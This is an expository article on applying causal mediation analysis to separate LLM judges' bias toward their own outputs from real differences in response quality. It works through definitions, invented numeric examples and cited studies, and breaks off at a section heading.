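# Separating authorship bias from output quality in LLM judges with causal mediation analysis

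## Why a judge's preference for its own output is hard to interpret

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually written by other language models. Developers and researchers use judges because human grading is slow and expensive, and because open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check. Judges sometimes grade their own responses alongside those of other models, and several studies have found that they rate their own higher. Those responses may be better, the judge may be biased toward them, or both. Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods that divides the effect of one variable on another into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. For judges, it divides the effect of authorship on the verdict into the part that runs through response quality and the remainder.

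### What a judge does and where its verdicts go

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) described the two formats that most later work uses. In single-answer grading, the judge receives a question and one response. The judge is prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then give a rating from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two responses, labeled A and B, and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie.

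A judge's verdict often depends on the order of the two responses. Zheng and colleagues generated pairs of very similar answers and showed each pair to LLM judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%, mostly because it picked whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree.

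Public leaderboards rely on such verdicts. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of long office projects called AA-Briefcase, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judges for the test's pairwise comparisons. The developers of all three judges also have models on the leaderboard. The firm assigns each comparison to one judge drawn from the three, to reduce bias toward submissions from the judge's own model or family. This spreads any such bias more evenly, but a developer with no judge on the panel doesn't benefit from it.

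Judges also select data. In *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded every pair rated below 10, which cut the test set for one book from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. Other developers use judges to choose preference data for training models.

Verdicts can also serve directly as training rewards, as scores or pairwise choices, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes. *AudioRSI* (2026) uses no outside judge. Instead, a copy of the model being trained compares that model's candidate lines of reasoning in pairs. Each candidate earns a reward equal to its average result against the rest of its group, plus a reward for a correct outcome. Because every candidate has the same author, an equal bonus for self-written text would cancel out, but a preference for the model's most typical phrasing would remain, and training could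 reinforce it.

### Self-preference, family preference and the raw gap

The easiest quantity to compute is the raw gap, which is the judge's mean score for its own responses minus its mean score for other models' responses. Self-preference, in the strict sense, is the extra favour a judge gives its own responses beyond what their quality warrants. The literature does not use the term consistently. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts every choice of the judge's own response as self-preference, then divides those choices into legitimate and harmful ones, of which only the harmful ones are self-preference in the strict sense.

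Family preference is the same kind of extra favour for responses from the judge's own model family, for example when a large Qwen model grades a small one's responses. It can occur even when no judge grades its own output.

An invented example shows why the raw gap does not measure either. Suppose a judge rates quality accurately on a ten-point scale, then adds a fixed bonus, possibly zero, to the scores of its own responses.

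| Case | Quality, own | Quality, others | Bonus for own | Score, own | Score, others | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers, no bias | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Equal answers, bias | 7.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Slightly better answers, some bias | 7.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Worse answers, strong bias | 6.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |

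An analyst who sees only the last three columns cannot tell the rows apart. In symbols,

$$\text{raw gap} = (\bar{q}_{\text{self}} - \bar{q}_{\text{other}}) + b,$$

where $\bar{q}$ is mean quality and $b$ is the bonus. That is one equation with two unknowns. A raw gap of zero is no more informative, since a judge with inferior answers and a matching bonus would produce it too.

Real judges show the same ambiguity. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each make 30 selections of story ingredients from a common pool and then rate all 300 selections from 1 to 7. Raw gaps ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6, which rated its own selections higher than the others, to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which rated its own lower. Seven gaps were positive and three were negative. Nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections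 among the best, so Kimi's gap may partly reflect the quality of its selections rather than a bias toward its own work.

Family comparisons have the same weakness. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) computed how much more each judge supported its own family than it supported the others. Across four families, this difference correlated at 0.95 with a strength rating inferred from each family's wins and losses, so it mostly measured which families wrote better answers.

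An alternative is to compare the score a judge gives its own response with the scores other judges give that response. This comparison also reflects judge severity, meaning how harshly a judge scores all responses, whoever wrote them. Severity cancels out of a single judge's raw gap if it shifts all of that judge's scores equally, but not out of a comparison between judges.

Some papers still use raw averages as evidence of bias. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, presents average scores for three models' responses and attributes the judges' more favourable scores for their own output to self-enhancement bias. Unless quality is held fixed, such averages are consistent with every row of the table.

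### The early findings

Zheng and colleagues introduced the term "self-enhancement bias" to this field, borrowing it from social psychology. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from three proprietary models (Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and three open ones (LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B). LLM judges compared all pairs of answers, as did 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. To test for bias, the study checked whether a model won more often under its own judgment than under human judgment. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

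Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed, because they had little data and the differences were small. More data alone would not have settled the question. Comparing the judge's votes with human votes controls for quality only partly, because human votes are an imperfect measure of it. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of GPT-4's extra preference for its own answers may therefore reflect merit that the humans missed at first, although some experts may simply have deferred to GPT-4. Judges also favoured some other models more than humans did, which suggests that they have general tastes. In a separate test on 23 answers, Claude-v1 preferred a version padded with repeated list items 91.3% of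 the time. A judge with that taste will favour any long-winded author, including itself if it is long-winded.

Zheng and colleagues noted that it is hard to rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality. Model rankings on the *Arena-Hard* benchmark are ambiguous for the same reason. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT models ranked slightly above their place in human preference and Claude models below it.

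Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether a model prefers its own text because it recognises it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a human, and asked in separate questions which was better and which it had written. Each score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition. GPT-4 scored 0.705 for preferring its own summaries on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail, with recognition scores of 0.672 and 0.747. Llama 2's scores were all close to 0.5.

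After GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on 500 XSUM articles to recognize its own summaries, its recognition score on that dataset rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898. Across many such training runs, the relationship between the two scores was close to linear.

The linear correlation between self-recognition and self-preference does not establish that recognition drives preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge. Their control runs give one reason for doubt. After GPT-3.5 was trained on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary, its scores on that dataset fell from above 0.4 to 0.169 for recognising its own summaries and 0.188 for preferring them. This result fits the correlation, but it also fits an account in which the model learned one habit, choosing the longer text, and applied it to both questions.

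The study also doesn't isolate quality. For the published version, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators and collected 900 human comparisons. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, both well below GPT-4's preference for its own summaries. They infer that GPT-4's preference is out of proportion to the real difference in quality. That is plausible, but human annotators vary in taste and attention, so a small, steady difference in quality can split their votes 57 to 43 even though a consistent judge would pick the better summary nearly every time.

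Their other argument is that when two models compare their own summaries with each other's, their rates of self-preference add up to more than one, so on some articles both must prefer their own. Unequal noise can produce the same sum. Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the order changed, which keeps its score near 0.5 whichever summaries it compares. If GPT-4 had preferred its own summaries to Llama 2's at exactly the human rate of 0.63, the sum would have been 1.13 with no bias in either judge. The published paper still lists controlling for true quality as future work. Later re-analyses, including *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026), attribute much of the early evidence of self-preference to judges' uncertainty on questions they could not answer well themselves.

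### A causal vocabulary for judging

The language of causal inference makes it possible to say exactly what these studies lacked.

The **treatment** is the variable whose effect we want to know. For judges, it is authorship, usually coded 1 when the judge wrote the response and 0 when another model did.

A **potential outcome** is the result that would follow under one value of the treatment. For a given prompt, $Y(1)$ is the score the judge would give if it had written the response, and $Y(0)$ is the score it would give if the other model had. In medicine, researchers can observe only one of the two, since a patient either takes the drug or does not. With LLM judges they can observe both, because both models can answer the same prompt and the judge can score both answers. When all models answer the same prompts, the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ is the raw gap. However, researchers cannot observe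 the score the judge would have given its own response if that response had been exactly as good as the other model's. The formal definitions of direct and indirect effects depend on scores of this kind.

A **confounder** is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose a judge's own responses in some dataset mostly answer coding prompts, the other model's mostly answer requests for poems, and the judge scores code generously. Topic then creates a raw gap even if authorship has no effect. Giving every model the same prompts removes this confounder but leaves others. For example, a hard prompt lowers the quality of the responses and makes the judge's verdicts more erratic, so difficulty confounds the relationship between quality and verdict.

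A **mediator** is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. For judges, the main mediator is quality, because a different author writes a better or worse response and the judge scores it accordingly. Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on the question. In the study of news summaries, which tested whether recognition causes preference, quality is a possible confounder. If GPT-4's summaries are noticeably better, the same signs of quality could lead GPT-4 both to recognize them as its own and to prefer them.

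A **causal diagram** records such assumptions as arrows between variables. An arrow means that changing the first variable could change the second even if the other variables in the diagram were held fixed. In the basic diagram for judging, one path runs from authorship to quality to the verdict, and a separate arrow runs directly from authorship to the verdict. The direct arrow represents every influence of authorship that bypasses quality, such as an author's name in the prompt, a style that suits the judge's taste, the judge's recognition of its own text, or its familiarity with wording it finds predictable. In the table of invented scores, the difference in quality comes through the first path, the bonus comes through the direct arrow, and the raw gap is their sum.

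**Randomisation** means letting chance set the treatment, so that no confounder can influence it. Zheng and colleagues mention that if the order of the answers is random, a judge's preference for the first position favours neither author on average. An experimenter can also randomise the author's name in the prompt, or which of two models answers a given question. Randomising the model measures the whole effect of authorship without confounding, but it cannot separate the part due to quality from the rest, because changing the model also changes the quality of the answer.

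## Defining the direct and indirect effects of authorship

Dividing the effect of authorship on the verdict into direct and indirect parts requires exact definitions of both. Epidemiologists faced the same problem with exposures and diseases. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) separated the direct effect of an exposure from its effect through an intermediate variable. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) applied those definitions to causal diagrams and called the results "natural" effects.

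### Four effects

Let $A$ be authorship (1 if the judge wrote the response, 0 if the other model did), $M$ the quality of the response and $Y$ the judge's score. $M(a)$ is the quality the response would have if author $a$ wrote it, and $Y(a, m)$ is the score the judge would give if the author were $a$ and the quality were $m$. For example, $Y(1, 6)$ is the score if the judge had written the response and its quality were 6. $Y(1, M(0))$ is the score if the judge had written the response but its quality were what the other model would have achieved on the same prompt. $E$ is the average over prompts.

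The total effect is the change in the average score when authorship switches from other to self and quality changes with it:

$$\text{TE} = E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))].$$

When both models answer every prompt, this is the raw gap.

The controlled direct effect sets quality to one level $m$ for every response and switches only authorship:

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1, m)] - E[Y(0, m)].$$

It can take a different value at each level of quality.

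The natural direct effect also switches only authorship, but it lets quality vary from prompt to prompt, as it does in the other model's responses:

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))].$$

The natural indirect effect holds authorship at self and moves quality from the other model's level to the judge's own:

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(1, M(1))] - E[Y(1, M(0))].$$

The average $E[Y(1, M(0))]$ has a plus sign in the natural direct effect and a minus sign in the natural indirect effect, so it cancels when the two are added:

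$$\text{TE} = \text{NDE} + \text{NIE}.$$

This is plain arithmetic, and it holds whatever rule the judge uses to turn quality into scores.

*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) describes a trial of a programme that gets smokers to quit. Quitting may prevent heart attacks partly by preventing high blood pressure. The natural direct effect here is the change in heart attacks if everyone quit but each person's blood pressure stayed as it would have been had they gone on smoking.

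The natural direct effect can be zero even when a controlled direct effect is positive. Pearl imagines a drug that works only when taken with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when given the drug. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because it holds aspirin use at its level without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin supplied is positive. Similarly, a judge might give its own responses a bonus only when they are correct. On a question that the judge's model gets right and the other model gets wrong, the natural direct effect of authorship is zero, because it holds correctness at the other model's value, which is incorrect. The controlled direct effect with the response held correct is the full bonus.

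The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Pearl points out that holding the mediator constant blocks the path through it, but there is no variable we could hold constant to block the direct path. Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect therefore doesn't generally give the indirect effect through quality.

The natural effects depend on $Y(1, M(0))$, which is never observed. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which every participant undergoes both exposures, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. An experiment in which both models answer every prompt has the same limitation.

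### A worked example

Take an invented judge and measure quality on a ten-point scale. The other model's responses have a mean quality of 6 and the judge's own have a mean of 7. The judge scores responses by the rule

$$Y = c + 0.1A + 0.5M + 0.05AM,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on the level of another. Here the bonus for the judge's own work is $0.1 + 0.05M$, so it grows with quality. The rule gives four average scores.

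| Author | Quality level | Symbol | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Other's (6) | $E[Y(0, M(0))]$ | $c + 3.00$ |
| Self | Other's (6) | $E[Y(1, M(0))]$ | $c + 3.40$ |
| Other | Self's (7) | $E[Y(0, M(1))]$ | $c + 3.50$ |
| Self | Self's (7) | $E[Y(1, M(1))]$ | $c + 3.95$ |

The total effect is 3.95 − 3.00 = 0.95. If we switch authorship first and then quality, this splits into a natural direct effect of 0.40 and a natural indirect effect of 0.55. If we switch quality first, quality accounts for 0.50 and authorship for 0.45.

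Both splits are correct. Authorship adds 0.40 to the score of responses of the other model's quality and 0.45 to the score of responses of the judge's own quality. The difference of 0.05 is the interaction between authorship and quality. It appears only when both change, so it is counted toward whichever is changed second. One analyst could therefore report that 42% of the raw gap is direct and another that 47% is, even if they agree on how the judge behaves.

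Papers split the total effect differently. The natural indirect effect defined above, which holds authorship at self, is what Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. Pearl's natural indirect effect holds authorship at other, so it is 0.50 in this example, and adding it to the natural direct effect gives only 0.90. In Pearl's theorem, the total effect is the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of switching back from self to other, which gives 0.40 − (−0.55) = 0.95.

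The controlled direct effect in this example is 0.40 at quality 6, 0.45 at quality 7 and 0.55 at quality 9.

Without an interaction the ambiguity disappears. A simpler judge with the same total effect follows the rule

$$Y = c + 0.40A + 0.55M,$$

again with a quality gap of 1. The direct effect is the coefficient on authorship, 0.40, at every level of quality. The indirect effect is the slope on quality times the quality gap, 0.55 × 1 = 0.55. The order of the steps no longer matters, and Pearl's definitions give the same numbers as Robins and Greenland's. A regression that omits the interaction term assumes that the judge behaves this way.

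### What "changing the author" can mean

The symbol $A$ hides a choice, because an experimenter can change the author of a response in at least three ways.

The experimenter can change the producer by sending the same prompt to a different model. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) frames evaluation this way, with the model as the treatment and the annotation it receives as the outcome. Changing the producer changes the whole text, including its quality.

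This treatment is better defined than many in research on human writing. *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference* (2019) considers the direct effect of a "male" label on an online post's score, while allowing that the author's gender also affects the post's tone, style and topic. Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data*, object that nobody can know what a person would have written if they had been of another gender. With language models, the experimenter can run the other model and observe what it writes.

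The same objection applies to $Y(1, M(0))$, however. Nobody can tell the judge's model to write as it normally does but at the other model's quality. Lowering a response's quality from 7 to 6 could mean inserting a factual error, cutting a useful step or muddling the explanation, and the judge may react differently to each. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that a controlled direct effect makes sense only if the analyst can describe a well-defined intervention on the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) likewise asks anyone who uses a natural direct effect to explain how the intervention would work in practice.

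Richardson and Rotnitzky also describe a possible answer, which is to divide the treatment into two components, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that does not affect the mediator. For authorship, one model could supply the content of a response and another the wording. The division works only if wording has no effect on quality.

The experimenter can instead change the stated author, the name that the judge sees in its prompt. Zhang and Zhang, following the statisticians Greiner and Rubin, recommend this kind of approach, in which the experimenter studies the reader's perception of a trait rather than the trait itself. The treatment then happens when the judge reads the name, and the text can stay identical. With identical text, quality cannot change, so the total effect of the label is also its direct effect. Even $Y(1, M(0))$ becomes observable, since the experimenter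 can put the judge's name on the other model's response. However, the question is narrower, and a real model's name also conveys the model's reputation, as Chae and colleagues point out.

Finally, the experimenter can change the recognisable style, for example by having an editor rewrite the other model's response to look like the judge's work. In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) separate the effect of a property the writer intends, such as politeness in a complaint, from the effect of the property the reader perceives. They prove that the two effects are equal under certain conditions, one of which is that readers always perceive what writers intend. For judges, the matching condition is that a judge always recognises its own text. GPT-4 fell far short of this on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues tested, so the effect of having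 written a text can differ from the effect of seeming to have written it.

A model's style also has many parts that can be changed separately, including vocabulary, layout, length and habits of hedging. Zhang and Zhang call this kind of trait "a bundle of sticks", a phrase they borrow from research on race. A researcher has to decide which parts the rewrite should change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use language models to rewrite responses and accept that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable. In their method, the wording of the rewriting instruction determines which attribute changes.

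The choice of treatment can change the conclusion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and then rank all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places closer to first than the other seven judges ranked it. For 200 of the questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with the true authors named, and this average advantage fell slightly, from 1.24 places without names to 1.15 with them. Because most of the favour was present when the judges had only the text, an experiment that varied only the names would have found almost no bias, or a slight bias in the opposite direction.

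### Why a blind judge's direct effect depends on the definition of quality

A blind judge is one that sees no stated author. It receives a prompt $x$ and the text of a response $T$, and its score depends on those two things and on chance:

$$Y = f(x, T, \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the random variation in the judge's output. Authorship does not appear in this formula. If two models both answer a question with the single word "Paris", a blind judge has no means of treating them differently, except by chance. For any fixed text $t$,

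$$E[Y(1, t)] - E[Y(0, t)] = 0.$$

If the analyst takes the whole text as the mediator, the direct effect of authorship is zero and the indirect effect is the entire raw gap.

This remains true even when the judge recognises its own writing perfectly, because it can do so only from features of the text. It also holds when the judge and the author are the same model, which may explain why $f$ rewards certain texts but doesn't make $f$ a different function depending on who wrote the text. The argument fails only if information about the author reaches the judge by another route, such as a conversation history showing that the judge wrote the response.

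A direct effect reappears when the analyst replaces the whole text with quality. Divide the text into its quality $M$ and all its remaining features $R$, such as layout, length and phrasing, and write the score as $g(M, R)$, leaving out the prompt and the random variation. A different author changes both. The natural direct effect keeps quality at $M(0)$ and lets everything else change:

$$\text{NDE} = E[g(M(0), R(1))] - E[g(M(0), R(0))].$$

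For a blind judge, the "direct" effect of authorship is the effect of text features that differ between authors and that the analyst does not count as quality. If the judge in the worked example were blind, the 0.40 would be the combined effect of those features, and $A$ would only be a proxy for them.

The size of the direct effect therefore depends on what the analyst counts as quality. Suppose the simpler judge in the example is blind. Of its raw gap of 0.95, suppose 0.35 comes from the greater accuracy of the judge's own responses, 0.20 from their completeness, 0.25 from their tidy layout, and 0.15 from wording that is familiar to the judge.

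| What the analyst counts as quality | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy, completeness and layout | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Everything the judge rewards | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The judge, responses and scores are the same in every row. Analysts attribute most of the gap to bias if they count only accuracy as quality, but to merit if they also count layout.

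An analyst who adjusts for the whole text still has to choose which parts of it count as quality. In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study treatments that are properties of a text, such as whether an email is polite or rude. Once the entire text is fixed, the probability that the email is polite is either 0 or 1, so no two emails can have the same text and differ in politeness. This is called a failure of overlap. Gui and Veitch therefore hold fixed the parts of the text that also reflect other influences, such as the topic, and estimate the effect through the part determined only by politeness. This is a version of the controlled direct effect. A study of judges has to make a similar division between quality and everything else, and where to make it depends on what people want from the responses, not on the causal diagram.

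A reported direct effect can also be wrong under the analyst's own definition of quality. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows that the estimated effect of one feature of a text is biased if the analyst represents the rest of the language poorly, because this leaves out relevant features. In the example, an analyst who defines quality as accuracy alone is correct to report 0.60. An analyst who defines it as accuracy and completeness but measures only accuracy will also report 0.60, although the correct value under that definition is 0.40.

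### Which effect answers which question

The best choice of effect depends on what the judge is for.

A leaderboard should rank models by the quality of their responses, so its operators want to know what gap would remain if the judge treated its own responses like everyone else's. In the worked example with the interaction, that gap is $Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0)) = 0.50$, which is Pearl's version of the indirect effect. Pearl compares this to sex discrimination in hiring. If employers could not learn an applicant's gender, any remaining difference in hiring would come through qualifications, and the indirect effect would predict its size. Pearl adds the condition that the employer has no other indication of gender. Hiding the author's name from an LLM judge does not meet that condition, because the text itself carries signs of its author. A rival developer might instead ask how much its existing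 responses would gain if the judge treated them as the judge's own. That gain is the natural direct effect, 0.40.

Other common measures estimate different quantities. Ansari and colleagues report how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's, which mixes quality with bias just as the raw gap does. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer higher in 99.4% of comparisons, but the full panel also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet ranked its own answers 0.32 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Comparisons with outside judges change the judge while holding the text fixed. Authorship has no effect on a blind judge when the text is fixed, so these comparisons measure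 differences between judges rather than the natural direct effect.

The controlled direct effect is the natural choice for filtering training data, because the bias near the cut-off matters most. If the judge in the worked example discards every response that scores below $c + 4.5$, a response by the other model needs a quality of at least 9 to be kept (0.5 × 9 = 4.5), while one of the judge's own needs only 8 (0.1 + 0.55 × 8 = 4.5). The natural direct effect of 0.40 describes responses of average quality, so it understates the bias at a strict cut-off, where the bonus for the judge's own responses is larger. Cut-offs this strict occur in practice, as in *DKL*.

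Testing whether a judge acts on identity, as an auditor might want to, requires a different experiment. If the judge is told who the author is, the experimenter can change the name and hold the entire text fixed. With a blind judge, a direct effect of style is not enough to show that identity matters, because a judge that likes short sentences will favour a model that writes them, including itself, without registering who the author is. Hiding the names does not rule out recognition either, since a judge could still infer the author from the style. Ansari and colleagues nevertheless describe their finding as an affinity for a model's own output rather than recognition of it, on the grounds that the judges did not know who had written what. To settle the question, a study would have to treat recognition as a separate mediator.

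### Does a style that the judge values belong to quality?

Researchers disagree about which text features count as quality, and the longest-running dispute concerns length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use the same causal split as studies of self-preference but attach the opposite labels to its parts. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues treat the direct effect of the model's identity as quality, and the indirect effect that runs through response length as bias. They fit the regression

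$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general advantage of model $m$ over the baseline $b$, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is its standard deviation, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. Because tanh flattens out, each extra increment of length matters less. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

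Under this definition, quality includes everything about a model that affects the verdict, except length and any other features the analyst adds to the regression. It therefore includes any preference GPT-4 Turbo has for its own phrasing. Dubois and colleagues mention self-preference as a separate bias and suggest adding features for other biases to the regression.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" gives good evidence that uncontrolled length distorts the results. One GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be verbose. Controlling for length narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation across models with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

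Yet length can bring real value. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares AlpacaEval's results with human preferences for several kinds of GPT-4 response. Humans preferred its concise responses to the benchmark's reference answers in 10.8% of cases. The judge's raw win rate for these responses was 16.0%, and length control raised it to 35.2%. For responses labelled "Quality Enhancement", the win rate was 66.7% with human judges, 70.2% with the LLM judge and 49.4% after length control. In both cases length control moved the judge's win rate further from the human one. The paper also gives an example of the opposite error, in which GPT-4 chose a needlessly long answer to a simple question. Length control can improve a ranking of many models and still remove credit that a particular longer answer deserves.

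Adjusting for length can also reward missing content. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cut most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The unadjusted win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to length. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

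*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that for many questions the right length is undefined. It proposes stating a length in the instruction, so that keeping to it becomes part of doing the task well. The same could work for some aspects of style. For example, if a user asks for a table, a judge that rewards tables is rewarding quality.

When the prompt doesn't specify a standard, human taste is the obvious one to use, but it has limits. AlpacaEval originally left length and style uncontrolled because humans showed similar biases in the data its designers had analysed. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's biases, probably more than they could have exploited human biases, according to Dubois and colleagues. Expert taste is even harder to classify. Ansari and colleagues suggest that their judges' affinity may come from a shared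 style or from preferred kinds of evidence. Of the two, only the preference for certain kinds of evidence could be sound medical judgement. Their physician review might help to distinguish them, but it was still incomplete when they reported the results.

The judge's own taste seems the hardest standard of quality to defend. If quality means whatever the judge rewards, the direct effect of authorship on a blind judge's scores is zero by definition, and no evidence could reveal a bias. It is more useful to define quality by what the response is for, before looking at the judge's scores, and to report the direct and indirect effects under more than one definition where people disagree. In the invented example, counting layout as part of quality lowers the direct effect from 0.40 to 0.15. Readers who disagree about whether layout is part of quality can still agree that it accounts for 0.25 of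 the gap.

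## The assumptions behind the split and how LLM judges break them

Both natural effects depend on $Y(1, M(0))$, the score the judge would give its own response if that response had the other model's quality. An analyst can't observe this score and has to infer it from observed scores. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) sets out conditions that make the inference valid, mainly sequential ignorability.

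### Sequential ignorability and the mediation formula

Let $X$ stand for what the analyst records about an item before any model answers it, such as the topic and difficulty of the prompt. Sequential ignorability has two parts:

$$\{Y(a', m), M(a)\} \perp A \mid X = x,$$

$$Y(a', m) \perp M(a) \mid A = a, X = x.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Both lines must hold for every quality level $m$ and for both values of $a$ and $a'$. The first line rules out confounding of authorship with quality or with the verdict. The second rules out confounding of quality with the verdict, which requires that quality vary as if at random among one author's responses to similar prompts.

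The second line also has two requirements that are easy to miss. It allows adjustment only for variables fixed before authorship, so it fails if authorship changes something that affects both quality and verdict. Because $a$ and $a'$ can differ, it is also what statisticians call a cross-world condition, meaning that it covers quantities from situations that cannot both occur, such as $Y(1, m)$ and $M(0)$.

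The last two assumptions are overlap and consistency. Overlap means that both authors produce responses at every relevant quality level for every kind of prompt. Consistency means that the score depends on who the author is and how good the response is, but not on how the response came to be that good.

Under these conditions, the unobserved average follows from observed ones through the mediation formula:

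$$E[Y(a, M(a'))] = \sum_x P(x) \sum_m E[Y \mid A=a, M=m, X=x]\, P(M=m \mid A=a', X=x).$$

The analyst computes $E[Y(1, M(0))]$ by taking the judge's average score for its own responses at each quality level and weighting it by how often the other model reaches that level on similar prompts.

Suppose quality is measured only by correctness. The judge's model answers 80% of questions correctly and the other model 60%. The judge gives its own responses an average of 8 when correct and 5 when incorrect, and the other model's responses 7 and 4.5. The raw gap is 7.4 − 6.0 = 1.4. The formula gives $E[Y(1, M(0))]$ = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, so the natural direct effect is 0.8 and the natural indirect effect is 0.6.

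With a continuous quality measure, analysts usually fit two linear regressions:

$$M = \alpha + \beta A + e, \qquad Y = c + \delta A + \gamma M + \kappa A M + u.$$

The natural direct effect is then $\delta + \kappa\alpha$ and the natural indirect effect is $\beta(\gamma + \kappa)$. With the values from the earlier worked example, $\alpha = 6$, $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, these are again 0.40 and 0.55. Many psychologists use an older procedure that omits the interaction and looks for mediation only if the total effect is nonzero. Imai and colleagues show that requiring a nonzero total effect is unnecessary, because direct and indirect effects can cancel.

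The regressions produce two numbers whether or not the assumptions hold, and for LLM judges each assumption can fail in its own way.

### Confounding of authorship

If every model answers every prompt, the first line of sequential ignorability holds by design, but it can fail in logged data. Frauen and colleagues describe routers, which send each query to one of several models. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, that model can look worse in the logs than it is. A judge from the same family as the larger model might then appear to have no family preference, because the extra credit it gives that family offsets the effect of the harder prompts.

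Discarding items can reintroduce the problem into a balanced experiment. If one model refuses hard prompts more often than the other and the analyst drops only the refusals, the two models' remaining responses answer different sets of prompts. Dropping both models' responses to any prompt that either one refuses keeps the comparison fair, but the result then applies only to prompts that neither model refuses.

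### Confounding of quality with the verdict

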